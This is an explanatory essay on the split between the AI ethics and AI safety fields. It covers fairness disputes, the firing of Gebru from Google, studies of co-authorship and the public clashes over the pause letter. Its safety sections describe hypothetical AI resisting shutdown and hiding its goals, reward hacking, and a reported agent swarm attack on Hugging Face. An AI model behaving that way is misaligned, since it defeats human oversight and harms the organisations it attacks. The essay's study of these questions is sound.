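# The divide between AI ethics and AI safety

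## What are AI ethics and AI safety, and where did each come from?

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research and advocacy that deal with the harm artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics work mainly on harm from systems already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance, loss of privacy and poor conditions for the workers who label training data. People in AI safety work mainly on catastrophes that far more capable systems could cause, above all the possibility that humans permanently lose control of such a system. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. A good deal of research on language models could belong to either field.

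When an AI system does harm, the two fields tend to explain it differently. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) observes that safety researchers usually look for a badly specified objective, one that led the machine to pursue the wrong target. Ethics researchers usually take a "sociotechnical" view, which means they look at the machine together with the people, institutions and historical data around it, and ask whose interests the target served.

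### AI ethics: a risk score, a face audit and two conferences

AI ethics became known for its work on algorithmic bias, in which a system's errors or decisions unfairly harm one group more than another. An August 2022 Vox column gives the example of a system that learns from biased records and then refuses women a credit limit it would grant a man with identical qualifications. This can happen without anyone intending it.

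The best-known dispute over such bias concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores from 1 to 10 how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained two years of scores and matched them with later arrests. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had given a medium or high score to 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones low risk.

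Northpointe (later renamed equivant), the company behind COMPAS, rejected the charge. In *Response to ProPublica*, it objected that ProPublica's error rates did not account for the two groups' different reoffending rates, and maintained that the scales were equally accurate for both. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

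Both sides could point to correct figures. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of white defendants (505 of 854) reoffended. The rating therefore meant nearly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, which is the kind of fairness ("predictive parity") that Northpointe had in mind. But among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants medium or high risk, which gives ProPublica's figures of 45% and 23%.

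Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two results go together. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of people with a high rating who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high. Then:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which makes the first factor about 1.6 times as large for the Black group. If a vendor adjusted the tool so that PPV and FNR matched exactly across the groups, Black defendants who would never have reoffended would still be wrongly flagged about 1.6 times as often as their white counterparts. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Unless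 the scores predict perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates, a given score cannot correspond to the same chance of reoffending in both groups while reoffenders have the same average score in both groups and non-reoffenders do too. This applies to scores from human judges as well as computers.

Mathematics therefore can't determine which measure should count. In its reply to the company, ProPublica suggested that a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. The value of *p* itself is also questionable, because "reoffending" here means a new arrest, and ProPublica cites researchers who suspected that bias in the justice system distorts such figures. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", which partly explains why a field that began with computer scientists soon drew in lawyers and sociologists.

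The second founding case was simpler, since nobody had a rival definition of fairness to offer. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. They suspected that the usual test sets hid a problem: in two common ones, 79.6% and 86.2% of the subjects had lighter skin. So they built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted the faces by skin type as well as by sex. These are the error rates they found:

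| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

None of this was visible in the products' overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. The European parliaments tended to publish sharper photographs, which could have skewed the results, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were of comparable quality and skin types varied widely. All three products again did worst on darker-skinned women. The audit tested gender labelling, not the identification of individuals, so its percentages don't apply to police face recognition.

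*Gender Shades* appeared at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. According to ACM FAccT, as the conference has been called since 2020, it grew out of more than four years of workshops on fairness in machine learning, and the organisers expected over 450 people. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) first met in New Orleans the same month. AIES has published work on both alignment and fairness, so the two fields were never completely separate.

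### AI safety: from an argument to a research agenda

AI safety began further from the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer without a degree, helped found an institute on the subject in 2000 and spent the following years arguing, largely online, that a machine much smarter than people could kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then set out the standard academic version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

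Häggström, who mostly sympathizes with AI safety, reduces the core of the argument to two theses. The first is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so being intelligent doesn't in itself make a machine care about people. The second is that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, because a machine can better achieve its goal if it stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps anyone from changing that goal. Together, these theses imply that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal has a reason to resist its owners and to hide this until it is strong enough to win.

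Loss of control means that the people who built an AI system can no longer correct it or shut it down. The standard illustration is a superhumanly intelligent AI that runs a paperclip factory and is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It starts turning the solar system into paperclips, and it ignores orders to stop because stopping would prevent it from making more.

One objection to the argument is that a mind able to outwit humanity would also see that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses knowing what humans value with sharing those values, though he concedes that nobody has proved the framework as one proves a theorem. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the computer scientist Aaronson says he had followed Yudkowsky's circle since about 2006 but kept his distance. It had neither experiments nor a rigorous mathematical theory,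 and he saw no way for researchers to discover their mistakes without one or the other. He changed his mind about the prospects only when systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave researchers something to test.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, had already connected the thought experiments to ordinary machine learning. It concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend, and its running example is a cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (negative side effects). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may cover the mess up (reward hacking). Its owner can't inspect every room, so it has to learn from occasional checks (scalable oversight). It must not put a wet mop into an electrical socket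 while trying out new ways to mop (safe exploration). What it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift).

An engineer can work on each of these problems without any view about superintelligence, and that did a lot to make the subject respectable. The older fear still underlies these problems, however. Roytburg and Miller connect side effects with Bostrom's paperclips, and scalable oversight with the difficulty of supervising something more intelligent than its supervisors. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort and became a major source of funds for the field.

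The cleaning robot and COMPAS are more alike than they look, because each serves a stand-in for what people wanted. COMPAS predicts arrests, while a court wants to know about future crimes. The robot's owner wants a clean room, but the robot produces one in which it detects no mess. The *Vox* column made much the same point when it described alignment as the problem of bias writ large.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure from Google

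By 2020 both fields were studying large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which word comes next. The most influential critique from AI ethics was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published at FAccT in March 2021. When they wrote it in 2020, Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team.

Their paper questions the race to build ever bigger models. Training them takes a great deal of money and energy, and the people who suffer most from a warming climate are the least likely to benefit. Using more text from the web does not make the data diverse, because the people who write most online are over-represented. OpenAI, for example, chose the training text for GPT-2, an earlier model, by following links from Reddit, whose American users were disproportionately young men. The data sets also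 become too large to document, so nobody can say what prejudices a model has absorbed. The title refers to the claim that a language model strings words together by probability without reference to meaning (whether this is still true of current systems is disputed). The paper also warns that readers, who can't help finding meaning in fluent text, will trust it more than they should. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues wanted developers to weigh these problems before building a model, and to put more effort into choosing and documenting their data.

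The paper became famous before it was published. In November 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She replied with conditions, including that the company tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and wrote that if Google did not meet them, she would discuss a date for leaving. She also sent colleagues an email that sharply criticised Google's treatment of women and minorities. On 2 December the company told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

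Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her for criticising its technology and its record on diversity. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that she had sent the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the company had taken her at her word about leaving. The two accounts agree on most of the events, but differ on whether an offer to negotiate a leaving date amounts to a resignation, and on whether the review was an ordinary quality check or a way to suppress an awkward paper. More than two thousand Google employees signed a protest. Many in AI ethics concluded that a company would tolerate their work only while it stayed convenient, and Gebru went on to found an independent institute.

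### "Near-term" and "long-term"

For years, people distinguished the two fields by calling AI ethics issues "near-term" and AI safety issues "long-term." These labels were tolerable while nearly everyone thought the feared systems were far off. Häggström points to the most ambitious forecast of 2020, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median estimate put transformative AI three decades away. In 2022, the *Vox* column still described disaster as coming "as soon as a few decades from now."

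After that the estimates shrank, and by 2024, Häggström writes, they were often in the single digits of years. He proposes dropping the labels, since calling something "long-term" only confuses people when many leading experts think it may happen this decade. His proposal makes sense even if the short estimates are wrong, because using "long-term" means assuming an answer to when such systems will arrive, which is one of the things in dispute. Events have also blurred the labels. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), published by OpenAI, covers a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face that a swarm of OpenAI's own agents had likely carried out. The attack was nowhere near an extinction, but it was a failure of control that had already happened. "Near-term" fits badly too, because a biased lending system can deprive a family of a house and leave the next generation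 poorer.

Newcomers often don't realize that AI ethics and AI safety are separate fields. Aaronson didn't until he took leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. In a lecture that November, he told students that "AI ethics", "AI safety" and "AI alignment" all sound like synonyms to an outsider, but he had learned that ethics and alignment were "two communities that despise each other". He compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, rival factions in Monty Python's *Life of Brian* who hate each other more than they hate the Romans. He wanted a single science that would cover every worry about AI, from the most immediate to the most speculative.

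## Who is in each camp, and are there really two?

Neither field has a membership list, so people usually identify the camps by a few well-known names and by where researchers publish. This works for prominent figures but much less well for everyone else.

Many of the best-known people in AI ethics are academics or run small organisations. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin runs the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) calls this camp the reformers and adds Safiya Umoja Noble, Meredith Broussard, Rumman Chowdhury and Cathy O'Neil, who had been warning about inequality in algorithms for years.

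*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own, and much of the field's newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. Yudkowsky helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The physicist Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, and Holden Karnofsky helped found Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds a good deal of safety research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award, lent the cause scientific prestige when they began issuing public warnings after the release of ChatGPT. According to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, a guide from September 2026, most people who now warn of disaster come from AI companies, academia or both. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, runs Anthropic,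 which builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world, and critics call that hypocritical.

Plenty of people belong in neither group. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has spent years dismissing their fears of extinction, but he isn't an AI ethicist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are harder to place. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the tendency of both utopians and dystopians to treat it like a separate species. This sounds close to AI ethics, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they are moving away from writing about AI's present and near-term effects and towards its medium-term future.

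Others belong to both camps. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, has written about catastrophic risk and about the relation between the two fields. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI includes both fields in its name.

### Gender, race, discipline and geography

People usually describe AI safety as mostly white men with elite degrees, and AI ethics as led by women and people of colour. This may well be right, but the evidence for it is limited.

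*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that some people in AI ethics criticize safety researchers for being predominantly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, which the critics say leaves them with blind spots. The paper gives no percentages.

 

The three-factions essay acknowledges that exact statistics don't exist, and notes only that many leaders of the ethics camp are women, people of colour or LGBTQ. The seven leaders of that camp named above are all women, but seven famous people are not a representative sample of those who wrote the thousands of papers in either field.

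The disciplines are a little clearer. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and science and technology studies (the social study of how science and technology develop). They trace AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, and add that many of its members now come from a particular community devoted to preventing existential risk. This intellectual history does not show what share of either field trained in computer science, philosophy or law, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list as an open question. They also write that scholars have begun to study the safety community, but that equivalent work on the ethics community is "largely lacking".

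Geography is the least documented difference between the camps. The two largest studies of the divide, both discussed below, cover thousands of papers but report no breakdown by country, gender or race. Roytburg and Miller come closest to a headcount. At twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they found 9,634 authors who wrote only on safety, 7,264 who wrote only on ethics and 3,792 who wrote on both. By that count, neither field is small relative to the other.

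### The case that views are plural

Bristow and colleagues call the division a "false binary". They begin with two stereotypes, each combining several beliefs. The stereotypical ethicist cares about social harms, thinks their causes are social, thinks the excitement about AI is hype, and rejects effective altruism. The stereotypical safety researcher cares about extinction, thinks the problem is technical, thinks the excitement is justified, and is an effective altruist.

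Bristow and colleagues argue that these beliefs often don't go together, as they would have to for the binary to be accurate. Someone can think that AI will soon do most economically useful work and also that AI companies hold an undemocratic amount of power. People also disagree about whether intelligence can be quantified, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether competition between countries leaves developers any real choice. Answers to these questions may correlate with the two camps, but many people hold combinations that match neither stereotype. Views don't divide neatly by politics either, since both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't.

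The names "ethics" and "safety" add to the confusion because each side's concerns also fit the other's label. The safety side's concern for future generations is an ethical position, and the biased policing systems that worry the ethics side are a safety problem for the people they target.

Political scientists have long regarded the sorting of opinions into exclusive groups as a risk factor for destructive conflict. One reason is that it removes what Bristow and colleagues call "surprising validators", people who openly agree with the other side on some point and so make that side easier to understand.

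They think the differences are real. In their view, one of the root disagreements is over how likely AI is to escape human control. They also see a difference in values, because safety research tends to count everyone's interests equally, including those of people not yet born, while ethics research gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

Bristow and colleagues say in their extended abstract that they drew heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts. They withheld several references to protect individuals, so readers can't check them. The existing maps of opinion that they reproduce are diagrams by individual observers. Investors, open-source developers and AI security professionals are further groups, but their existence doesn't disprove a rift between the ethics and safety camps. The stronger point is that people inside each camp hold mixed views, but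 Bristow and colleagues give only examples and don't say how common such views are.

### NPR's map and its rivals

By September 2026 even general news outlets had given up on two sides. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, wrote a guide for the American public broadcaster NPR, which Texas Public Radio also carried. It has six headings:

- effective accelerationists and the "tech right", who want faster development and little regulation
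- the populist right, such as Steve Bannon, who worry about jobs, children and the power of technology companies
- "safetyists", such as Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*
- effective altruists, including Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Amodei
- AI ethics, with Gebru as its example
- people who see AI as a normal technology

The line between safetyists and effective altruists is the least clear. McQue says effective altruists generally provide the money, while safetyists do the research and campaigning. But Yudkowsky has spent his career on research and campaigning, and Amodei runs a company. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* instead describes Yudkowsky as the godfather of the "doomers" and the founder of the rationalists, a movement that tries to help people think more clearly. The Standard puts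 Yudkowsky, Amodei and Hinton in a single group.

Senator Bernie Sanders is also hard to classify. He is a socialist, but the guide mentions him under the populist right, as Bannon's partner at a conference in Washington. His demands there included a permanent ban on superintelligence, which is closer to what many safetyists want than to any distinctively right-wing position.

People in the AI debate can be grouped in different ways, depending on the question being asked. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorts them by whether they want to slow AI down, speed it up or do something in between, with a separate label for those who have changed their minds. An ethicist and a safety researcher could easily fall into the same group. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, read manifesto-style texts and found three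 groups: existential risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars. Their classification keeps the ethics–safety split, as does McQue's, but these classifications call into question whether it is the only division that matters.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship, which is easier to count than opinion. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language technology, and AI ethics and safety. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept the papers that matched at least one, and had a language model remove those that weren't about either subject. That left 6,442 papers.

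Each paper then got a score, equal to its safety matches divided by all its matches. A score of 1 meant a pure safety paper, 0 meant a pure ethics paper, and anything in between meant a "mixed" one. Authors got scores the same way, from all their papers together.

Roytburg and Miller next built a network of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Homophily, the share of links that join people from the same camp, was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one field.

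That description is hard to reconcile with their own table. Of the 4,564 authors, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328, or 51%, were mixed. If half the authors belong to neither camp, it is unclear how more than four-fifths of collaborations could fall inside the camps.

The published percentages suggest an answer. Suppose that every author counts as either safety or ethics. For each link between the camps, a 73.5% share implies 73.5/26.5 = 2.77 links inside safety, and a 68.2% share implies 68.2/31.8 = 2.14 links inside ethics. The overall share inside a camp is then:

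(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This is exactly the published figure, so the calculation seems to have no third category. Roytburg and Miller can't have dropped the mixed authors, because homophily would then be 100%. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper, since any keyword in it would make at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller most likely assigned each mixed author to the side he or she leaned towards. In that case the 83.1% reflects leanings, and many of the authors it covers have published on both subjects.

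Some of the separation also comes from the method, which labels authors using the same papers that link them. Co-authors therefore share keywords and tend to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller's figure was far higher than in networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling also removes this built-in similarity, so the test can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from it. A comparison with two other neighbouring specialities would have helped, since researchers everywhere mostly write with people who study the same thing.

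The other famous result, as stated in the abstract, is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The detailed results are about authors rather than papers. A connection here is the shortest chain of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of these chains. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with many others, so we can learn little from it about the divide.

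The results on distance are also mixed. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, which suggests some separation. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs can, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

The keyword lists were also imprecise. In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the lists found 90.7% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but their false-positive rates were 41.3% and 56%. The language model then removed irrelevant papers with good accuracy, but the score that placed each paper in a camp still came from the keywords. "Transparency" is on the ethics list and "AI transparency" is on the safety list. The safety list also includes words as ordinary as "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper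 that mentions validation could be scored as mixed.

This also counts against the 51% figure. The more papers someone has written, the more chances they have to match both lists. Among all authors, including those with a single paper, only 18.3% were mixed, and among papers, 9.5% were. The table does show that the two communities aren't sealed off from each other, but it doesn't establish that half the field shares both sets of worries.

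### Who engages with whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked a different question: when researchers in one field write a paper, what do they do with the other field? They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything from FAccT and AIES since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Papers can take one of four approaches, or "modes of engagement":

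- *Radical confrontation* means actively trying to discredit the other side. It can expose hidden assumptions, but it can also turn into personal attacks.
- *Disengagement* means refusing to deal with the substance of the dispute, for example by treating it as community drama and getting on with technical work.
- *Compartmentalized coexistence* means sharing a venue or a project while each side keeps to its own agenda. One team handles fairness, another handles alignment, and nobody asks how the two affect each other.
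- *Critical bridging* means stating the disagreements openly while looking for problems on which the two sides can work together.

To apply these definitions, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how seriously the paper engages with the other field's positions, and the integration score measured how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. A confrontational paper scores high on engagement and low on integration, and a coexisting paper does the reverse. A bridging paper scores high on both, and a disengaged paper scores low on both. They excluded nineteen papers whose full text was unavailable.

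| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) | 32 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) | 59 |

The remaining 95.4% of papers were disengaged. Open hostility is therefore very rare in the research literature, though ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to show it. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is based on 32 papers and may partly reflect where people argue. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss discussions on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers can easily air grievances.

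They define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal, but they apply the label to any paper that scores low on both scales. That could include a paper on detecting outliers in data by someone who has never thought about AI ethics and so hasn't refused anything. The figures on references are more informative, since they show that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field, and most of the rest mention it only in passing.

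When papers engage with the other camp, the shared topic is whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers discuss moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Robustness, which means engineering systems to keep working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, is a topic in a fifth of the disengaged papers and in none of the 91 bridging or confrontational ones.

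To check the language model's judgements, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 that it had classified as disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed, and changed their own scores when they found the reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are not an independent check, because the model's reasons had influenced the revised scores.

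The check on disengaged papers was also small, covering only 100. Even if the model had been right about all of them, it could plausibly be wrong about up to 3% or so of the other disengaged papers. That is roughly 100 papers, which is a lot compared with the 163 in the three rare modes. With that many errors, well over nine in ten papers would still be disengaged, but the exact ratios between the rare modes might change.

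The boundary between the fields is also rough. Every AIES paper counts as ethics, even if it is about alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer label for safety research that draws on social science. That is where one would expect to find people who belong to both fields.

### Two literatures, more than two opinions

Both studies support a modest version of the two-camp view. Researchers mostly write with people who lean the same way, and most papers in either field never refer to the other. Someone could build a career in AI safety without reading an ethics paper, and could even more easily build one in AI ethics without reading a safety paper. Specialisation would produce much of this separation even without hostility.

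Neither study asked researchers what they believe, and a paper's topic doesn't reveal everything its author worries about. Someone who writes about face recognition may also be concerned about superintelligence, for example. Among the 163 papers that engaged with the other field, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 15 broad themes, none of them significantly more common on one side than on the other. That sample is small and unusual, and a language model coded it without an independent check. Still, the result fits the argument of Bristow and colleagues better than it fits the stereotypes. The conference where researchers publish is a decent guide to whom they write with and cite, but a poor guide to which risks concern them.

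## Which public clashes set the camps against each other?

When Aaronson told his students in November 2022 that the two communities despised each other, few outsiders had noticed. Over the next year, the two sides argued in magazines, open letters and television interviews. Some of the disputes were about facts, such as whether anyone was close to building a machine as intelligent as a person. A lot of them were about tone and standing: who had exaggerated, who had kept quiet at Google, and who had the right to speak for the people AI harms. The two kinds of dispute are best judged separately, because someone who let colleagues down can still be right about a risk.

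### Gebru's essay on effective altruism

Wired published Gebru's essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* on 30 November 2022, shortly after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency company FTX went bankrupt. Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's largest donors.

Gebru argued that effective altruism was helping to cause the harm she worried about. Effective altruists had decided that an AI apocalypse was the most pressing problem, and their careers service, 80,000 Hours, listed AI safety research and AI governance as its top two careers. Billionaires with the same concern funded laboratories that promised to build AI safely. OpenAI began in 2015 with a $1 billion commitment from backers including Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. Anthropic raised $704 million in 2021, most of it, she wrote, from billionaires in the movement. In her account, OpenAI's release of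 GPT-3 in 2020 set off a race to build larger models, which produced hateful text and disinformation, as she and her co-authors had warned.

The weak point is the claim that this money caused the race. Two of her examples are Galactica, a Meta model for scientific writing whose public demo lasted three days, and the image generators of the start-up Stability AI. She doesn't connect either company to effective altruism, and both presumably had ordinary commercial reasons to build them. OpenAI may well have started the race, but the essay doesn't show that the race would never have happened without the movement's donors.

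A member of the movement's online forum reposted the essay and suggested a database of "misinformation targeting EA". Another member thought this was a waste of time and dismissed such articles as "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces". A third disagreed with Gebru about the movement but accepted much of what she had written about existing systems, and thought the best way to prove her wrong was to work on the problems she raised. A few forum comments can't represent a whole movement, but none of the three disputed her account of who had funded what, and the first two didn't discuss her argument at all.

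### The pause letter and its first footnote

Four months later the other side made the news with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which became public on 28 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Bengio and Musk were among the first to sign, and the list eventually reached 31,810 names.

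The letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The first work in the footnote is "Stochastic Parrots". Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had described risks to society, but from programs that they believed understood nothing, so citing the paper for the dangers of human-competitive intelligence contradicts one of its main points.

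The paper's authors disowned the letter within days. Fortune (2023) reported that Bender complained the letter seemed to feed the hype about AI while claiming to warn of its dangers. Margaret Mitchell, another author, had also been forced out of Google after Gebru's departure. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she objected that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The article also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

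In their full reply, published on 31 March by Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023), the authors made three main objections. First, they argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" inflates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. Second, they traced the letter's worries to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harm. Third, they agreed with the signatories that unelected technology executives shouldn't be the ones to decide, but they objected to leaving the decisions to academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of these systems.

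They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which isn't quite right. One harm they listed was the spread of synthetic media. The letter asks whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and it calls for watermarks to identify synthetic material, a proposal they endorsed. It also calls for liability when AI causes harm. But it doesn't mention the exploitation of workers or the taking of data, and it mostly treats the damage as yet to come.

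Another footnote caused particular offence by listing eugenics, alongside human cloning, among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" on which society had already "hit pause". Gebru and her colleagues answered that eugenics was a real and harmful practice, not a potential one, and that it had never stopped. The footnote was careless, especially since critics already suspected the signatories of caring more about imagined victims than real ones, but it has no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea.

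The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered several of these complaints on the same day. The institute replied to Mitchell's question about GPT-4 by saying that the total computation used in training was a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, named discrimination and damage to labour among them, and said it had supported the European Union's AI Act. It called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". In response to the complaint about hype, it said it assumed that machines able to match the best humans at almost any task might arrive sooner than many expected, but acknowledged that it could be wrong.

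By the end of that week, the two sides were closer on regulation than their language suggested. Both wanted companies to answer for the harm their products cause, and neither wanted executives to decide alone. They still disagreed about whether the feared machines were realistic, and Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors did not trust the institute's motives. Bristow and colleagues credit this exchange with making the tension between the fields widely known.

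### Hinton, Whittaker and the word "existential"

Hinton's resignation from Google became news on 1 May 2023. The next day he explained himself on CNN, saying that AI systems were becoming smarter than people and that everyone should worry about "how we stop these things getting control over us", as Korn reported in *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*. He also told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

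People who had fought Google from the inside took this badly. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Mitchell was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken up during his decade in a position of power at the company, especially after Gebru's removal. She called it a privilege to be able to jump past discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

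Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, was harsher. She had organised Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for American military drones, and says the company pushed her out in 2019 (Google says she chose to leave). In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said she hadn't seen him at any of the protests or heard him object when Google hired a union-busting firm. In her view, senior people who stay silent while a company punishes critics are endorsing the punishment. When Hinton said it was easier to voice concerns after leaving, she answered that it might be easier but wasn't more effective, because employees have power when they can collectively refuse to do the work.

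All of this concerns Hinton's standing to speak, and it reflects badly on him. But whether he supported Gebru in 2020 is not evidence about whether a machine could escape control. He didn't respond to Fast Company's request for comment.

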